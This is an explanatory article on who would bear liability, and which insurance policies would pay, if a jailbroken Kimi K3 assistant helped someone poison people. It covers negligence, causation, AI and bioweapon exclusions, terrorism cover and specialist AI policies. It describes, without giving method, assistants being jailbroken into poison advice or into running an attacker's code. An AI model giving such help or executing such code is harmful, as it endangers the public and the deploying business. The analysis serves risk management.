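When someone runs a downloaded copy of Kimi, Moonshot has no record of the conversations to give police. A record of who downloaded the weights would help little, because thousands of people have innocent reasons to want them and anyone can pass on a copy. Police would have to start with other leads, such as a tip from a relative, an informer or an odd purchase of laboratory supplies. Once they had a suspect, they might find conversations saved on a seized computer or bills for rented accelerators. K3's size helps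 a little, because few people can run it without renting hardware from a company that knows who is paying.

Prosecution therefore works best against people who use hosted models or have already begun the physical work. It is much less effective against someone who researches a plot privately and hasn't bought anything yet, and it may not deter an attacker who expects to die. In those cases, controls on dangerous materials and checks by companies that make DNA to order are probably more dependable than anything a government can do to the model, because they apply whichever chatbot the person used.

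## Who would pay for harm done with a jailbroken model?

Quite possibly nobody would pay in full. The attacker would be liable but would rarely have enough money, and the victims would find it hard to prove that a company's chatbot had caused their injuries. Even if they won, the company's insurer might refuse to pay, because more and more business policies exclude AI-related claims, and some also exclude poisons and diseases used as weapons.

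The insurance press began covering the Kimi case on 30 September. Rosanes (2026), in *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed*, wrote that Moonshot's six-week silence raised questions about safety controls that cyber and technology policies "have yet to answer". No insurer appears to have reported a claim or stated a position on the findings, so current policy wording is the best guide to what would happen.

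### Who could the victims sue?

Suppose an American travel company puts an assistant on its website to help customers plan trips. The assistant is Kimi K3, which a hosting company runs on its own computers. A user jailbreaks it, gets advice on making a poison, and injures 40 people at a railway station.

The case against the attacker would be easy to prove, since the poisoning was deliberate, but nearly worthless if the attacker is dead or poor. Liability insurance wouldn't help, because it normally excludes injuries the insured person intended. That exclusion doesn't affect the travel company, which intended no harm.

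The victims would probably allege negligence against the travel company. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused their injuries. American courts are often reluctant to make a business pay for a stranger's crime, but they are more willing if the business could have foreseen it. Mindgard's findings would help the victims, because a company that built on Kimi after September 2026 had public warning that the safeguards could fail. A jailbreak alone doesn't prove carelessness, since people can jailbreak almost any model. The victims would have a better case if the company had no filter, or if it let a travel assistant answer questions about poisons at all.

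Causation would probably be the hardest thing for victims to prove. They would need to show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without the assistant's help. This is the legal version of the question about uplift, and both sides could cite the research so far. A court might be able to settle the question from records of the conversation. If the attacker reported that a preparation had failed and the assistant corrected the mistake, the link to the injuries would be strong. The company could argue that the assistant made no difference if it only repeated textbook information.

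The company would also argue that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the injuries. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but they are less likely to when the precaution the company failed to take was meant to prevent that kind of crime.

The victims would have a weaker claim against the host if it only supplied the model and left the filters to the travel company. The host's contract may give the travel company that responsibility, but it doesn't bind the victims, who never signed it, and mainly determines how the two companies split the cost. The victims' claim would be stronger if the host had noticed repeated jailbreak attempts and done nothing.

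Mindgard warned Moonshot privately, but too late for victims to argue that Moonshot had ignored the warning before releasing K3's weights. They could argue that Moonshot should have tested the model properly. They might also call K3 a defective product, although American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Even if they won, collecting the money from a company in Beijing would be slow and uncertain.

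The travel company might not be able to make Moonshot pay either. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, customer-facing chatbots don't count as "Model as a Service" under K3's licence, so a business like this one can use the model without negotiating an agreement with Moonshot. It would then have no negotiated promise of compensation. Customers of closed models sometimes get such a promise. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such promises often concern copyright, however, and might not cover a poisoning.

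The travel company is the most likely to end up in court, because it is in the United States, served the attacker directly and probably has insurance.

### Which of the company's policies might respond?

| Policy | What it usually pays for | Would it pay the poisoning victims? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | Possibly, unless an exclusion applies |
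| Cyber | The company's costs after an attack, and claims over security or privacy | Unlikely, because such policies usually exclude physical injury |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Other people's financial losses when a technology product fails | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against the company's leaders, often by shareholders | No, but it might pay for a shareholder lawsuit that follows |

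The company would probably turn first to its general liability policy, and it would have a reasonable claim if the policy had no AI exclusion. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

Standard cyber insurance is an awkward fit for the poisoning. Rosanes explains in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that these policies commonly pay when a person uses AI to attack the insured company, but typically exclude or don't address harm that the company's own AI does to someone else. The poisoning has features of both, because a person directed the AI, but the AI belonged to the company and harmed strangers. The insurer Chubb suggests that brokers check whether a client's cyber policy covers prompt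 injection, a related way of manipulating a model through its input, presumably because not all policies do.

Technology E&O insurance is mainly for businesses that sell technology, so the host is more likely to have it than the travel company. The broker Burns & Wilcox says it covers cases where an AI product fails and causes a third party financial loss, so it might help the host if the travel company sued over lost bookings.

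Directors' liability insurance becomes relevant if the company's share price falls and investors say its leaders misled them about the assistant's safety. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), such policies may cover claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities.

### How broad are the AI exclusions?

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Kimi clearly fits this definition. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply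 even when AI is one of several causes of a loss.

What a company is covered for depends on which form its policy includes. CG 40 48 excludes only "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, so a company with that form would keep its cover for claims by poisoning victims. CG 35 08 is for separate products liability policies.

CG 40 47 also doesn't specify whose AI has to be involved. Some insurers use narrower wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured". Under that wording, the travel company could argue that its customer was using the assistant, although offering it to the public is probably a use as well.

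The insurer Berkley has gone furthest, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary policies. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", including failures in the "containment" of AI and the insured company's statements about AI risks. These policies would almost certainly not cover a shareholder lawsuit over a jailbroken assistant.

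Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (November 2026), Lucas reported that they were spreading and that most clients had not checked their cover. Most cyber policies do not contain them so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, an article from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. Insurance Journal reported that, as of July, there was no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions.

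A company whose policy has no AI exclusion might still face a dispute over coverage. Its lawyer would quote PropertyCasualty360's statement that adding one of the ISO forms will generally reduce coverage, which suggests that older policies covered at least some AI harm. The insurer's lawyer would quote the same article's description of the forms as clarifying that general liability insurance was never written with this risk in mind.

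### Poison, disease, terrorism and war

An insurer may not need an AI exclusion to refuse the claim. DAN Risk Retention Group's *Commercial General Liability Insurance* (2026), a policy for diving businesses, lists no AI exclusion among its endorsements, but it excludes any loss connected with the "malicious use of pathogenic or poisonous biological or chemical materials", whatever else contributed to it. If the travel company's policy had the same wording, the poisoning claim would almost certainly fail.

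Two other clauses in the DAN policy could have a similar effect. One excludes harm from communicable disease, whether or not anyone spread it deliberately. The other excludes injury, sickness or death arising from an unauthorised or malicious act involving the use of a computer system, a description that fits many jailbreaks fairly well. If the insurer invokes this clause, the policyholder has to prove that it doesn't apply.

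The poison exclusion would not apply to a shooting planned with the assistant's help. But alongside its AI forms, ISO introduced an optional assault and battery exclusion that applies to an assault "committed by anyone".

In the United States, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, although businesses can decline it. The Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack, but only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, so a poisoning for personal revenge wouldn't qualify.

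ISO has long offered insurers a form, *Exclusion of Certified Acts of Terrorism* (2007), that excludes every certified attack. Another ISO form, which InsuranceXDate describes, excludes certified attacks only if they involve nuclear, biological or chemical materials. With that form, the travel company would lose its cover for a certified poisoning but keep it for a certified bombing. The DAN policy covers terrorism subject to its other exclusions, so it would still not cover a terrorist poisoning.

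The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act expires in December 2027. The House of Representatives voted in June to extend it by seven years, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the Senate had approved its own version by late September, but that the two versions differed on important thresholds.

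War exclusions are less likely to matter. ISO's 2026 version, also covered in PropertyCasualty360's analysis, applies to war "regardless of the means used", including cyber means. It still requires a war, an insurrection or warlike action by a military force, so it would not apply to one person using a jailbreak. The same set of forms includes an optional exclusion for punitive damages, which a jury might award if the travel company had knowingly ignored warnings about Kimi.

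### If the attacker takes over computers instead

If the user makes the assistant run code on the travel company's servers and attacks another business from there, much as Mindgard believed an attacker could do with Moonshot's computers, the result is a more ordinary cyber claim. The travel company would need investigators, might lose bookings while its systems were down, and could face a lawsuit from the other business. Cyber policies commonly cover all three.

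The insurer might still dispute whether a customer who was allowed to use the assistant had gained "unauthorised" access. Coverage is also in some doubt for lawsuits that blame the AI agent itself. Hinton (2026) recalls in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that Erin Kenneally asked in 2025 whether a network security policy would cover customers' claims that a company's agents had broken into systems or destroyed data. A company that lets its assistant run code should get the insurer's answer in writing before it buys the policy.

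### Why is the risk hard to price?

Insurers set premiums largely from past losses, and they have almost none from harm done with jailbroken models. The Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2026), from a research body for the insurance industry, describes generative AI failures as having "few historical precedents". A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. But most AI litigation so far has concerned subjects such as copyright, privacy and misleading investors, which does little to help insurers estimate the cost of a poisoning.

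Losses that happen together are another problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It should expect about ten claims, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is well under 1 per cent, so $20 million would nearly always be enough. Now suppose all the companies use the same model and a single flaw would cause all their losses at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion.

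An article quoted by GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, warns that reliance on a few AI providers creates "digital monocultures" of this kind. Specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter are less worried, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They argued that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually concern insurers, though it will probably make cyber losses more frequent and severe.

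Jailbreak harm seems to fall between these views. One jailbreak might work on every assistant built on K3, but each loss still requires someone to use it and then carry out an attack, so a thousand separate poisonings are much less likely than a thousand companies losing service on the same day. The greater danger for an insurer is one enormous attack. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market.

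Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expects some insurers to charge more for the risk instead of excluding it, partly because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to businesses that use it every day.

### Specialist AI cover

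Several insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla (a start-up with backing at Lloyd's of London), already sell policies specifically for AI. Most cover models that perform badly or make things up.

Armilla tests a model before insuring it and records how accurate, reliable and safe it is. Insurance Business' *When chatbots go off-script* explains that the policy pays if the model later falls below that baseline. The insured company only has to show that the measurements got worse, which avoids an argument about negligence.

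This arrangement suits a model that deteriorates, but not one that was easy to jailbreak from the start. If an attacker could jailbreak a downloaded copy of K3 on the day the policy began, jailbreaking the same copy a year later wouldn't show a decline. If the baseline was a refusal rate, the policy might pay when new jailbreaks pushed the measured rate below it, but only if the insurer measured refusals under attack.

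To cover jailbreak harm properly, an insurer would have to test the whole assistant by attacking it, including its filters and tool access, and repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appeared. The travel company could reduce the risk, and perhaps the premium, by limiting the assistant to travel questions and logging suspicious conversations. It would also have to answer the insurer's questions about its AI accurately, since a false statement on an application can give the insurer grounds to reject a later claim.
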